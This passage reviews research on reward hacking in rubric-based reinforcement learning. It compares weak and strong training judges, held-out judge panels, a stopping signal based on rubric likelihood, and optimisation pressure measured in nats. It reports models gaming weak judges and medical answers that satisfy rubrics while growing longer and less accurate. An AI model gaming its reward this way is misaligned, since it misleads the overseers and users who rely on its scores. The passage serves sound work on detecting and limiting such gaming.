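In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one. They used three other models, kept out of training, to check whether the answers really met the newly credited criteria. In the medical runs, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one.

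On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. A sufficiently accurate measure can therefore remain useful as a training target for a whole run. But the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never showed when to stop.

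Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

None of these experiments trains on a measure in one run and holds the same measure back in another, which would be the direct test of which use lasts longer. There is still a good reason to expect a held-back measure to last longer, which is that developers optimise it much less. OpenAI measures the strength of optimisation in nats, a unit of information. Choosing the best of $n$ independent options applies

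$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats. Yang and colleagues saved results every 20 steps for 600 steps, so a developer who used the stronger judge to pick the best of those 30 versions would apply at most about 2.4 nats. The best-of-60,000 point at which OpenAI's true objective typically began to fall is about 10 nats. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure describes changes in a model's answers, not a choice between models. Repeatedly redesigning the training to please the same judge would also add to the pressure.

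Cost is another reason to keep a measure out of training. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as their training judge, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training answer.

A held-back judge can also overlook the same things as the training score, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. When the panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The medical model had been trained with the strong judge, so careless marking doesn't explain the reversal.

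About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A better judge doesn't reveal this problem if it uses the same rubric, so at least one held-back check should not depend on that rubric.
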